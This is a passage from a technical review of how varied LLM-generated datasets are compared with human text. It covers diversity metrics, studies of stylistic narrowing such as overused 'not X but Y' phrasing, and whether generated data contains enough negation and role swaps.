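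A dataset can therefore score well on embedding-based measures of diversity without containing any negation. Four affirmative sentences on unrelated subjects have a Vendi Score of 4. If a developer replaces two of them with negations of the other two, and each negation has a similarity of 0.94 to its original, the score falls to about 2.3. Selecting data for a high Vendi Score would favour the set without negation. Filters that remove near-duplicates by embedding similarity can discard counterfactual pairs for the same reason, depending on their threshold.

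The embedding models in these examples date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may register negation better. Existing models can also be improved. Cao gave more weight to the embedding dimensions that respond to negation, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes fine-tuning on generated sentences that contrast in negation and certainty. But to measure how much negation a dataset contains, a developer can simply count words such as "not", "no" and "never".

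### Why a score needs a reference

To tell whether a distinct-2 of 0.4 or a Vendi Score of 50 indicates a homogeneous dataset, the developer has to compute the same metric on real examples. The two sets also have to be comparable in other respects.

Text length is the most common problem. If a writer uses 5,000 different words in total, the type-token ratio can reach 0.5 in a sample of 10,000 words, but it can't exceed 0.005 in a million. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* concludes that scores for texts of different lengths aren't meaningfully comparable. Cutting every text to the length of the shortest is a crude remedy, and adding a shorter text would mean recalculating every score. The number of texts also matters because the Vendi Score can't exceed it.

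Format and shared prompts also change the scores. An instruction repeated in every example raises the compression ratio and brings the embeddings closer together, however varied the rest of the text is. A shared subject also brings embeddings closer together. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking generated test data for AI assistants, used 225 conversations about tourist attractions as its real dataset. The users' requests and the assistant's replies had a Vendi Score of only 9.8 out of a possible 225, so a generated set with a score of 10 would be about as varied as the original.

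The score also depends on the embedding model. Cao found that the E5 family of models gave similarities of at least 0.6 even to pairs that people had rated as unrelated. If plumbers and snow had a similarity of 0.6, the four sentences from the earlier example would score 1.65 instead of 2.

Noise raises most diversity scores. A file of random words repeats few n-grams and compresses poorly, so it looks more varied than any useful dataset. Wang, Maddi and colleagues added milder noise to the tourist conversations by blanking out words and having a language model fill the gaps. With 90% of the words blanked, the Vendi Score rose from 9.8 to 25.0, which they describe as greater diversity. But they also labelled each conversation with its city and type of attraction, and the entropy of these combinations fell from 4.26 to 2.55. The altered conversations differed more in their embeddings but covered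 the cities and attractions less evenly.

*Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) proposes including each item's quality rating in the score. This should reduce the credit for nonsense, as long as the ratings don't also penalise unusual but correct examples.

### Precision and recall against real data

Other measures compare generated examples with real ones directly. Precision is the share of generated examples that resemble real data, and recall is the share of real examples that the generated data covers. If real complaints are split equally between parcels, refunds and rude staff, but all the generated ones are about parcels, precision is 1 and recall is 1/3. An example counts as covered if its embedding is close enough to that of an example in the other set. *SynAE* bases the cutoff on the distance between an example and its k-th nearest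 neighbour in its own set.

These measures separate noise from real variety. In the blank-filling test, the precision of the assistant's final answers fell from 1 to 0.24, although the Vendi Score had risen. Wang, Maddi and colleagues also tested duplication by filling a growing share of the dataset with copies of one conversation. With 100% copies, the Vendi Score had fallen from 9.0 to 1.0 and the recall of the final answers from 0.92 to almost zero, while precision was still 0.99. Smaller amounts were harder to detect. With 10% copies, the Vendi Score was 9.2, slightly higher than with none.

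Recall can also fail to show that a dataset is poorly balanced, because a few varied examples can cover much of the real data even if the rest of the dataset repeats a single case. When 90% of the dataset was copies, the Vendi Score fell to 1.5, but recall was still 0.49.

Recall computed from embeddings has the same weakness with negation as other embedding measures, because a real negated sentence may count as covered by its affirmative version. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* describes a method without embeddings: training a small language model on the generated text and testing how well it predicts human text. If the generated text never contained "not", this model should predict the word badly. But its average score would change little, so a developer would have to look at the predictions for that word.

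### Do diversity scores predict accuracy?

Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, designed a pair of scores that also take balance into account. Both start from distances between embeddings:

- N is the average distance from a generated example to the nearest reference example.
- W is the smallest average distance that the generated examples would have to move to reproduce the reference set, with the right share of examples in each place. Mathematicians call this the Wasserstein distance.
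- κ is the average distance between two randomly chosen reference examples.

The scores are then

fidelity = exp(−N/κ)

diversity = exp(−(W − N)/κ)

Fidelity is high when every generated example is close to some reference example. Diversity is high when the generated examples are also spread over the reference set in the right proportions.

Suppose half the reference complaints are about parcels and half are about refunds, and the distance between two complaints is 1 if their subjects differ and 0 if they are the same. Then κ is 0.5. If all the generated complaints are about parcels, N is 0 and fidelity is 1. Half of them would have to move a distance of 1 to match the reference, so W is 0.5 and diversity is exp(−1), or 0.37. If a quarter of the generated complaints are about refunds, W falls to 0.25 and diversity rises to 0.61. Recall, as originally defined, would be 1 in this second case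 because both subjects occur.

Wang, Manole and colleagues first checked the scores on text with known topics. They assembled ten collections of academic papers or Wikipedia articles, each with ten topics, and added the topics one at a time. Diversity rose significantly in all ten collections, while fidelity showed no significant trend in eight of them.

They then tested the scores on generated training data for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems written by people. They made seven datasets of similar size, each by selecting a small share of the roughly 7,400 training problems as seeds and having GPT-4.1 write variations. The shares ranged from 0.1%, or about 7 problems with 999 variations each, to 10%, with 9 variations of each problem. The datasets differed mainly in how many original problems they came from. GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions.

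The reference was an eighth dataset with one variation of every original problem (100% of the seeds). The original GSM8K would have been a poor reference because people and language models write in different styles, and the scores would have reflected this difference as well as the one under study.

Wang, Manole and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on each dataset and tested it on GSM8K's test problems. Across the seven datasets, the correlation between diversity and accuracy was 0.973. For fidelity it was −0.670, which was not statistically significant. The model trained on the reference set was more accurate than one trained on the original problems, and this was also true of a 3-billion-parameter model. GPT-5.2's solutions may also have been easier to learn from, so this result doesn't show that the generated problems were more varied than the originals.

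The high correlation is encouraging but rests on only seven datasets, all from the same procedure. Both diversity and accuracy rose with the number of seeds, so counting the seeds would also have ranked the datasets well. The experiment doesn't establish that the score can predict which of two datasets from different generators will train the better model. It does show that the score can detect differences that clustering would miss, since Wang, Manole and colleagues found no clear groups when they applied standard clustering methods to the problems.

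### Coverage of topics and labels

A low score doesn't show which topics to add, so a developer can list the topics and check which ones occur in the data. Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, arrange the topics in a taxonomy, a tree that divides a subject into ever narrower categories, such as domestic cats, shorthairs and British shorthairs. A language model assigns each example to the category that fits best. Coverage is the share of categories with at least one example, calculated separately for each level of the tree.

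On five benchmark datasets, embedding-based measures showed real data to be sometimes more and sometimes less diverse than generated data, but real data almost always covered fewer categories. The coverage comparison favours the generated data, because Davidson and colleagues had used the same kind of taxonomy to choose what to generate. The taxonomies also came from a language model, and Davidson and colleagues found that such taxonomies contained 74% to 78% of the categories in ones written by experts. A dataset can therefore cover every category and still lack topics that the taxonomy omits. Coverage also doesn't measure balance, since one example is enough to fill a category.

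The entropy that Wang, Maddi and colleagues calculated for cities and attractions does take balance into account, and developers can use it for label coverage too. In the homogeneous set of 1,000 sentence pairs described earlier, "not" occurs in all 333 contradictions and nowhere else. Three labels, each with and without "not", make six possible combinations, but the dataset contains only three. Its entropy is log 3, or 1.10, compared with log 6, or 1.79, if all six were equally common. The six may not be equally common in real data either, so this maximum isn't necessarily the right target. Role swaps are harder to count, because a program has to identify who does what in both sentences. With either count, developers find only the gaps they thought to check for.

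## How do generated datasets differ from human ones?

Reading a sample of generated text can reveal differences that nobody thought to measure. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Faithful Synthetic Data with Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT for sarcastic and non-sarcastic tweets, and three of the researchers compared hundreds of generated texts with real ones. The generated tweets covered only a few topics. Their sarcasm was usually the most obvious kind, opening with "Oh" or "Wow", whereas people also use understatement, satire and rhetorical questions. The researchers could easily tell which tweets were real.

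Missing topics and missing kinds of sarcasm are gaps in coverage, so a classifier trained on the data gets no examples of them. A recognisable tone is a difference of style and may do less harm, because a tweet about a late train still covers that topic even if it is too well written. However, a classifier can also come to depend on the tone.

Truncated sampling can't explain the narrowness, because Veselovsky and colleagues had set temperature and top-p to 1 and penalised repeated words. They tried three remedies:

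- Grounding puts a real tweet in the prompt and asks for similar tweets or for a rewritten version.
- A taxonomy makes ChatGPT list ways of being sarcastic and then write tweets of each kind.
- Filtering uses a classifier to discard tweets that look generated.

They then trained a small language model on each dataset and tested it on real tweets. The table gives each model's macro-F1, a score that counts the rarer label as much as the common one, and the share of each dataset that a separate classifier classified as real.

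| Training data | Macro-F1 | Taken for real |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.48 | 4% |
| Grounding, similar tweets | 0.55 | 13% |
| Grounding, rewritten tweets | 0.55 | 15% |
| Grounding and taxonomy | 0.51 | 20% |
| Grounding and filtering | 0.26 | 56% |
| Real tweets | 0.60 | 95% |

Grounding closed more than half of the gap between tweets generated with the simple prompt and real tweets. But data that looked more real did not always train a better model. Adding the taxonomy made the tweets more convincing but lowered the model's performance, perhaps because it gave every kind of sarcasm an equal share, when a few kinds make up most real sarcasm. The filtered data looked the most real, though this result is partly circular because the filter used the same criterion. The model trained on that data had an accuracy of 0.27, about what it would get by calling every tweet sarcastic.

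The scores come from one task and one generator from 2023, and the finding about topics comes from reading rather than from a count.

### Labels, preferences and instructions

Das and colleagues found narrowing in other types of generated data, also with models from 2023 or earlier. For labels, they told five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, to answer as a variety of crowd workers and varied the sampling settings to encourage disagreement. The generated labels still varied less than the human ones. Four people rated the sentiment of a tweet in which a 22-year-old jokes about being old as 1, 2, 4 and 4, while ChatGPT rated it 1 all five times. A classifier trained on generated labels favoured majority opinions even more strongly.

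For preference data, GPT-3 chose which of two sentences was more positive or more negative. It tended to pick the one with stronger emotional words, while people did not. This didn't always make GPT-3's choices worse. In one pair, the human choice for the more negative sentence was "This place is not my #1 pick", while GPT-3 chose a sentence about "being treated like crap".

The evidence on instructions is mixed. Das and colleagues checked 800 examples from four generated datasets and found more errors in tasks with one correct answer than in open-ended ones. They then trained Llama 2 on 10,000 examples from each of two generated and two human-written datasets. Their scores don't consistently support their conclusion that the human instructions worked better. On one test set, the human-written Dolly scored 0.139, the generated Cleaned Alpaca 0.121, and the other human-written dataset 0.081.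 On a second test set, Cleaned Alpaca scored highest at 0.191, and Dolly scored 0.085.

Das and colleagues found that people structure free-form text very differently from one domain to another, whereas the models used much the same structure in all of them.

### Repeated sentence patterns

*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* has the best-known count of repeated structure. It counts templates, here recurring sequences of six part-of-speech tags, for nine models on three summarising tasks, with samples of 500 texts. The newest of the models are GPT-4o and Llama 3.

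| Task | Human texts with a template | Generated texts with a template | Human templates per 1,000 words | Generated templates per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 46% | 89–100% | 40 | 41–151 |
| News | 36% | 83–97% | 13 | 24–42 |
| Medical evidence | 83% | 67–100% | 49 | 11–52 |

The share of texts that contain a template can exaggerate the difference between models and people, because a longer text has more chances to contain one. Per word, GPT-4o's film summaries had almost exactly as many templates as the human ones, while Llama 3's had nearly four times as many. In news, every model used templates at close to twice the human rate or more. Medical reviews are formulaic even when people write them, and seven of the nine models used fewer templates per word than people did.

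The paper also tested OLMo-7B on the instructions used to generate Cosmopedia, a large dataset of textbooks, stories and blog posts. A template appeared in 99.1% of the resulting texts, compared with 82.6% when the model continued passages from its own pretraining data. Changing the temperature or top-p made almost no difference to the model's film summaries.

About three quarters of OLMo's templates were also among the common tag sequences found in its pretraining data, compared with a third of other sequences, so the model was mostly overusing ordinary constructions.

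### News stories with the same headlines

Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, analyzed grammar in more detail than part-of-speech tags allow. They used the English Resource Grammar, a computer grammar that distinguishes about 300 constructions, to parse 26,102 sentences from the opening paragraphs of New York Times articles and a similar or larger number from each of six base models from 2023: four sizes of LLaMA, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B. Each model had continued the articles from the headline and first three words. The headlines fixed the subjects, so the comparison is mainly about style.

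The journalists' text had slightly more varied grammar than any of the models' text. Its entropy over constructions was 3.342, compared with 3.221 to 3.284 for the models. That is equivalent to about 28 equally common constructions for the journalists and 25 to 27 for the models. The journalists used rarer constructions more often, such as participial clauses ("having tried that, ..."), while the models relied more on relative clauses and basic sentence structure.

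The result was the opposite for lexical types, with five of the six models using a more varied mix than the journalists. Lexical types are grammatical classes of words much finer than parts of speech. For example, "law" belongs to one type as an ordinary noun and to another when a clause completes it, as in "a law that ...". But the journalists had the larger vocabulary. When samples of 25,000 sentences were compared for each model, 5,302 to 6,212 dictionary entries occurred only in the human text and 2,015 to 2,745 only in the model's.

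Zamaraeva and colleagues also compared 12 individual journalists, who differed more from one another than from the models. The models barely differed among themselves. A dataset from one generator can therefore resemble an average journalist's writing but lack the variety of work by many authors.

Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, repeated the comparison with newer, post-trained models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Mistral 7B v0.3 and three sizes of Qwen 2.5) and articles from 2025. The journalists' grammar had hardly changed. The newer models used less varied constructions than the older ones and no longer had an advantage in lexical types.

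Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer made up 32% of the 2025 articles and 35% to 39% of the older LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral text, but only 1% to 4% of the newer models' text. Fragments made up 2% of the newer models' text, compared with 12% of the articles. A model trained on this text would therefore have hardly any short sentences or fragments to learn from. The newer models also tended to leave out names, dates and measurements, and GPT-4o wrote very few quotations.

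Post-training may not be the only cause, because the prompts also differed. The older models continued the text, while the newer ones were told to write as a professional journalist and produce a paragraph of several sentences. The comparison can't separate these two effects, but its result is consistent with the studies that found less variety in post-trained models than in their own base versions.

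### Stock phrases and polished prose

Counts of repeated phrases also suggest that generated text is more homogeneous, but they are harder to interpret. Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, compared 8 million words of human text with 8 million words from various unnamed models. The human text used 122,758 different words and the generated text 46,260. The number of different four-word sequences, divided by the total number of four-word sequences, was 0.89 for the human text and 0.69 for the generated text. "One of the most" occurred 870 times in the human text and 2,787 times in the generated text.

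The two collections were not matched by subject, which may explain some of this difference. Massaro also compared a 2022 memoir written by ChatGPT with an excerpt of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams*, an American historian's memoir. ChatGPT's book contains "as an AI" 110 times, while the most frequent three-word phrase in the Adams excerpt, "he could not", appears 22 times. However, this comparison covers only one early language model and one unusually accomplished writer.

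A better way to isolate style is to have a model rewrite human text. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from research papers on language processing published in 2022. They used prompts that their colleagues and students said they used. The rewritten passages had longer words, more adverbial clauses and less varied vocabulary. They also contained more negation, so generated text does not always have less negation than human text.

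Miletić and Falk found many of the same changes when they compared 37,760 papers from before and after ChatGPT's release. Some words, such as "prompt", became more common because the field had changed, while others, such as "utilize", reflected a more formal style. The rewritten passages reproduced the changes in general vocabulary but almost none of those in technical terms. This is good evidence that a generator can make the wording more uniform without changing the subjects. Twenty researchers who compared pairs of passages tended to find the rewritten ones clearer, so the new style isn't necessarily worse.

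GPT-3.5 often dropped references and dates when rewriting text. A developer who rewrites real text to preserve its range of topics could lose such details.

### When generated text is more varied

Generated text can also be more varied than human text, even from an old model. In *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023) repeated an earlier study in which crowd workers paraphrased requests to a bank, such as asking when it opens. Developers use such paraphrases to train a classifier that recognises what a customer wants. Cegin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same 30 sentences and similar instructions.

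| | Crowd workers | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases after removing duplicates and blanks | 5,649 | 5,170 |
| Different words | 946 | 1,218 |
| Average difference in sentence structure | 13.7 | 19.0 |

The last row counts the edits needed to turn one sentence's grammatical tree into another's. GPT-3.5's sentences were longer on average, which probably raised this count and may also have enlarged the vocabulary. The additional variety did no harm in training. On real requests from five existing datasets, classifiers trained on GPT-3.5's paraphrases were more accurate than those trained on the crowd workers' in three cases and about equally accurate in two. The largest difference was on flight bookings, where accuracy was 87.6% with GPT-3.5's paraphrases and 79.5% with the crowd workers'.

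The task avoided several causes of repetition. The 30 sentences set the topics, so GPT-3.5 didn't have to choose them. It wrote five paraphrases per request, so each could depend on the earlier ones, and the settings penalised words it had already used. The human texts were also an easier standard to match than those in the news studies, because paid workers paraphrasing a sentence may vary it less than real customers would.

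The crowd workers often replaced a name with an alternative, such as "NY" with "New York", but GPT-3.5 never did. Its paraphrases contained no slang or ungrammatical sentences, and about 5% were oddly formal, such as "Which area has an institution mainly dedicated to handling money matters?"

The result also depended on the generator. When Cegin and colleagues gave the same task to Falcon-40B, an open model of the time, only 2,897 of its 5,850 paraphrases were usable, and these contained 810 different words. Some outputs answered the customer's question instead of rephrasing it.

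### Newer generators and different prompts

In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) tested Qwen 3, Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and three sizes of Gemma 3, all newer open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They used four kinds of prompt. One only described the task, one added two human examples, one added examples of varying difficulty, and one also asked for ambiguous cases.

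The main measure was how easily another model learned each example, based on the probability it gave to the correct label throughout training. For sentiment and emotion, most of the generated datasets were easier to learn than the human ones. The choice of prompt had no consistent effect.

Two differences may explain why this seems to conflict with the sarcasm study, where real tweets in the prompt helped. Lago and colleagues reused the same few examples in every prompt for a given dataset, while grounding supplied many different tweets, which introduced new topics. The two studies also measured different things, since an example can be easy to learn and still be on an unusual subject.

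The clearest evidence of repetition came from preparing the data. Lago and colleagues removed near-duplicates within the generated data and between it and the human data. To match the size of the human datasets after this filtering, they often had to generate 3 to 25 times as many examples as those datasets contained. They attribute some of this to the conservative sampling settings they used for the grammar tasks.

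Removing the duplicates did not make the generated data equivalent to human data. On a five-level sentiment task, a classifier trained on the full generated datasets reached 38% to 43% accuracy, compared with 58% for one trained on the same number of human examples. Wrong labels could account for part of that gap, so it doesn't measure homogeneity alone. These generators are the newest in any of these comparisons with human text, and none of the comparisons includes the strongest models of 2026.

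## Do negation and role swaps go missing?

The few available counts mostly show more negation in generated text than in human text, though often in the same few forms. There are hardly any counts of role swaps. There are still plausible reasons to expect too few of both in generated data. For example, a developer who asks for 1,000 sentence pairs about interviews may get none in which a senator interviews a journalist, and few in which an interview did not happen.

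### Why a generator might leave them out

People usually say what is the case. A reporter names the minister who resigned and doesn't list those who stayed. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) suggests that because of this habit, negation may be underrepresented in the text that language models learn from. A generator trained on such text might also write mostly affirmative sentences unless the prompt gave it something to deny.

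Role swaps could go missing because the swapped version is often less plausible. Doctors examine patients far more often than patients examine doctors, so a generator that writes about both will probably make the doctor the one who examines. Preference training could make this tendency much stronger. Suppose a base model gives the usual roles in 90% of such sentences and swaps them in 10%. If preference training squares these probabilities and rescales them, as in the earlier example of typicality bias, the share of swaps falls to 1.2%.

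Both arguments are hypotheses. A direct test would compare how often negation and role swaps appear in generated and human text written from the same instructions. Even a generator that matched the human rate might supply too few examples, because a dataset meant to teach negation or word order needs more of them than ordinary text contains.

### Kinds of negation

Counting the word "not" is a start, but it misses several kinds of negation. García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a Dataset*, use a classification from English grammar. The most familiar kind, as in "The plumber did not inspect the boiler", is verbal (the marker belongs to the verb), analytic ("not" has no other function) and clausal (it negates the whole clause). Each of these properties has an alternative:

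- Non-verbal negation belongs to another part of the sentence, as in "The plumber inspected no boilers".
- Synthetic negation combines the denial with another function, such as being the subject, as in "Nobody inspected the boiler".
- Sub-clausal negation affects only part of the clause. In "Not long ago, the plumber inspected the boiler", the inspection did take place.

Negation can also be implicit, and searching for a list of negation words would miss it. Truong and colleagues give the example of a "normal chest x-ray scan", which means the scan showed no abnormality.

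*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) treats analytic and synthetic negation as separate features in a set of 67 grammatical features. It compares seven open models with human conversation, academic writing, how-to articles, fiction and news. The models differed from people in every setting, but the measure combines all the features into a single distance, so it doesn't show whether a model used more or less negation than people.

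### Counts of negation words

The most direct counts come from rewritten text. Miletić and Falk found that GPT-3.5 added negation when it rewrote passages from research papers. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) reports a similar result for loan officers' written assessments of borrowers. In one group of assessments, the score for negation words rose about 40%, from 0.014 in the officers' own text to 0.020 after ChatGPT refined it.

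But in both cases, the models were editing text that already contained claims to negate. A model that writes its own sentences might behave differently.

Proebsting and Poliak's sentence pairs provide some evidence on text written from scratch. The word "not" was common in the hypotheses from Mistral 7b, but it almost always predicted the label. Most of the other evidence concerns phrases that reject one thing in favour of another.

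### The overused "not X but Y"

Several of the researchers who compared generated and human news stories have since counted such phrases in research papers. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) gave three OpenAI models the titles and abstracts of 200 language-processing papers from 2019 and asked them to write a full paper for each abstract. The table shows how often two of the phrases occurred per 1,000 words in the original papers and in the models' first drafts.

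| Writer | "rather than" | "X, not Y" |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 | 1.23 |

The older GPT-4o used these phrases no more than people did, while GPT-6-sol used "rather than" about 18 times as often and "X, not Y" about 30 times as often. The count for "X, not Y" is less reliable because the search pattern also matched unrelated uses of "not" after a comma, especially in the human papers, so correcting it would make the difference larger. Three Claude models also used "rather than" more often than the 2019 researchers, though less often than the two newer GPT models.

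When GPT-6-sol revised its drafts in response to a critical review, "rather than" became slightly less common, but "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77 per 1,000 words. A developer who bans one phrase may therefore get more of another, although the model rarely replaced one with the other in the same sentence.

"Rather than" rejects an alternative without using a negation word, so these figures don't count all negation. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite a broader comparison, which counted phrases such as "not just" and "does not" in web articles on matched topics. GPT-6 Astra used them about 12 times as often as people did. The web may be changing too. In a sample of English-language web pages, Pew Research Center found that phrases of the "not X but Y" type rose from 0.87 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023 to 1.88 in the second half. The sample included pages written by people as well as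 by language models.

Some models also overuse "not X, but Y" in Chinese. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, gave five commercial models 1,061 Chinese prompts. The models used the Mandarin equivalent of the phrase 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as human writers. The human rate is uncertain because it rests on only 38 occurrences, in texts written for different prompts. Peng and colleagues also tested twelve smaller open models, and ten of them used the phrase at roughly half the human rate or less, so the excess depends on the model.

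Peng and colleagues also checked whether the context called for the phrase. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 classify 307 uses and then audited its labels. Only 1.3% of the uses were wrong, but 52.8% were unnecessary, either because nothing had suggested the rejected alternative or because the text had already ruled it out. In a small sample of 33 human examples, 33.3% were unnecessary.

Preference training may contribute to the habit. In two public preference datasets, the preferred answers were 14.7% and 26.5% more likely than the rejected ones to contain the Mandarin phrase. Its frequency also rose during preference training in both model families that Peng and colleagues could check, including Tülu 3. But when Zamaraeva and colleagues had Tülu 3 write English papers, it used "rather than" no more often after preference training than before. Companies don't publish the preference data for their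 commercial models, so the cause of the much higher rates in those models is unsettled.

The main risk for a developer is that the total count of negations seems adequate but their variety is poor. In "The visitor was a senator, not a journalist", the correct alternative appears beside the rejected one. A dataset could contain many such sentences but very few simple denials, such as "The journalist did not interview the senator", or sentences with "nobody". Counting each kind separately would reveal this.

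### Role swaps remain uncounted

Apparently no one has published a comparison of how often role swaps occur in generated and human text, perhaps because role swaps are harder to count than negation words. Test sets such as HANS include role swaps by design, so they are not evidence of how often a generator writes them unprompted.

The closest available evidence concerns the passive voice. According to *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026), expert reports contain more passives that leave out the agent, such as "findings are limited by the small sample size", than generated reports do. These passives put the thing affected first, so generated reports may vary the order of participants less. But a passive doesn't swap roles, since "The senator was interviewed" and "Someone interviewed the senator" describe the same event. For now, only the plausibility argument supports the claim that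 generators omit role swaps.

### Asking GPT-3 for both patterns

It's easier to find out what happens when a developer requests these patterns. In *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) used GPT-3 to extend two small test sets based on materials from experiments with human readers. One had 18 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences, and the other had 44 pairs with reversed roles. They aimed for 750 pairs of each kind.

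The negation prompt contained an instruction and four sample pairs, such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a tree". The role prompt included the pair "The journalist investigated which athlete the team had recruited" and "The journalist investigated which team the athlete had joined". The second sentence swaps the athlete and the team. It also replaces "recruited" with "joined", which keeps the sentence plausible but means the pair is not a strict role swap.

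GPT-3 produced many more sentences than the researchers could use. The table shows what they removed by hand.

| | Negation | Role reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences generated | 12,000 | 4,700 |
| Duplicates | 62.5% | 32.5% |
| Blank lines | 15% | 8.5% |
| No matching sentence | 8.75% | 14.3% |
| Wrong meaning or wrong reversal | counted under other faults | 7.4% |
| Other faults | 1.25% | 5.3% |
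| Kept | 12.5% | 32% |

Duplicates were the biggest problem, particularly for negation, where the required sentences were very short and left little room for variation. When GPT-3 wrote only half of a negation pair, it wrote the negated sentence, so missing negation was not the problem. Role reversal caused more errors of meaning, such as "The camper reported which book the girl had eaten".

After this cleaning, the generated negation set was more varied than one the researchers made by filling a template from published word lists. Its sentences ended in 63 different category words, such as "bird" or "tool", compared with 23 for the template. But the categories were less evenly represented. The most common, "animal", occurred three times as often as the rarest, "tree", while the equivalent ratio for the template was 1.5. The role sentences had a similar threefold difference. The negated sentences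 all followed the pattern "is not a", so the 750 examples covered only one kind of negation.

Shivagunde and colleagues then removed the last word of each sentence and had 22 models predict it. For the role sentences, GPT-3's five most likely guesses included the correct verb only 24.6% of the time, even though GPT-3 had written the sentences. This is weak evidence that GPT-3 misunderstood the roles, because people also found the exact verb hard to guess. With a single guess, people were right 10% of the time and GPT-3 was right 7.7% of the time.

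The larger sets did change conclusions about other models. For example, adding "not" changed the top guess of BERT, an earlier language model, in 16.7% of the original 18 pairs but in 35.9% of the pairs GPT-3 generated. A few dozen examples are evidently too few to judge how a model handles negation.

Because the prompts requested both patterns, these results don't show what GPT-3 would have omitted without those requests. They do show that this early generator could produce both, although most of its output had to be discarded.

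### Valid questions about negation, but easier ones

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, gave a newer generator, GPT-4 Turbo, a more difficult task. They wanted to reproduce CondaQA, a reading test in which people wrote questions about what follows from a negated statement in a Wikipedia passage. Each question comes with the original passage and three edited versions:

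- A paraphrase edit expresses the same negation in different words.
- A scope edit changes what the negation applies to.
- An affirmative edit removes the negation.

One passage describes a fire that destroyed nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car. The scope edit makes the car the only exception, which changes the answer to whether the man could still use his guitar from yes to no. The two versions are a counterfactual pair. People answered a question correctly for all four versions of its passage 81.6% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B did so 48.5% of the time.

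The original instructions for crowd workers produced mostly invalid questions, so Gill and colleagues wrote a prompt with explicit steps. GPT-4 Turbo had to identify the negated statement in the passage, restate it without the negation, consider what the negation implied, and then write a question. In a small trial, 37.5% of the questions followed the guidelines. The researchers then had the model write eight questions per passage and kept the first that passed a series of automatic checks. This way, 72.8% of 114 questions were valid.

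Scope edits also needed a special procedure. GPT-4 Turbo first wrote a question whose answer was the thing being negated, then edited the passage to change the answer. For affirmative edits, replacing a word such as "rarely" with "often" worked better than deleting the negation and tidying up the sentence.

Sixteen language-processing researchers then judged 31 generated and 31 human-written examples of each kind without knowing which were which. One of the paper's three authors also judged the generated ones. The table shows the share that each considered valid.

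| | Generated, author's judgement | Generated, outside researchers | Human-written, outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase edits | 90.3% | 77.4% | 64.5% |
| Scope edits | 87.1% | 64.5% | 61.3% |
| Affirmative edits | 93.5% | 83.9% | 90.3% |
| Questions | 77.4% | 64.5% | 58.1% |

The outside researchers also chose which example in each pair better followed the guidelines. Gill and colleagues report a general preference for the generated edits, but most of the margins were small. The generated version won by 10 to 6 for paraphrases, 12 to 11 for scope edits and 11 to 10 for questions, and the rest were ties. The safer conclusion is that the outside researchers saw no obvious loss of quality.

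The two versions nevertheless differed in difficulty. Gill and colleagues tested seven models on valid, unambiguous generated questions and on human-written ones, and most did better on the generated version. The exceptions were Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did much worse on the generated affirmative edits, for no reason the researchers could find. The models also ranked differently on the two versions, so a developer's choice of model could depend on which version they used.

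The human-written questions were much longer, which may partly explain why they were harder. Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the step-by-step prompts may also have made the generated questions simpler. They were making test data and did not measure its diversity or coverage, so their results don't show that GPT-4 Turbo left out particular kinds of negation. But the results suggest that a generated dataset can contain every kind of edit the developer requested and still consist mainly of easier cases.

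### Current models still mishandle negated questions

A generator also has to answer or label the negated examples it writes. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested eight models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" The questions came from six benchmarks on facts, logic and images. When a model answered the ordinary question correctly, the researchers checked whether it wrongly gave the same answer to the negated one.

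The models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of these cases. The rate was 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it. The questions are unusual, and a model might treat "not" as a typing error, so the rates may be lower for more natural sentences. The test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

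When the models did change their answer, they nearly always gave something of the right type, such as another city. But they tended to give the same replacement within each category, and were especially likely to fail when that replacement was the answer they had to avoid. Generated answers to negated questions could therefore be inaccurate and repetitive.

Training a model to respond to negation can make its answers less varied. On one benchmark, ordinary fine-tuning on negated questions raised the share of Gemma 3 12B's answers that changed under negation from 58.1% to 96.8%, but a single answer then made up about 92% of its responses in each category on average. Yoon and colleagues designed a method that strengthens the model's own response to negation, and it achieved almost the same improvement with little loss of variety.

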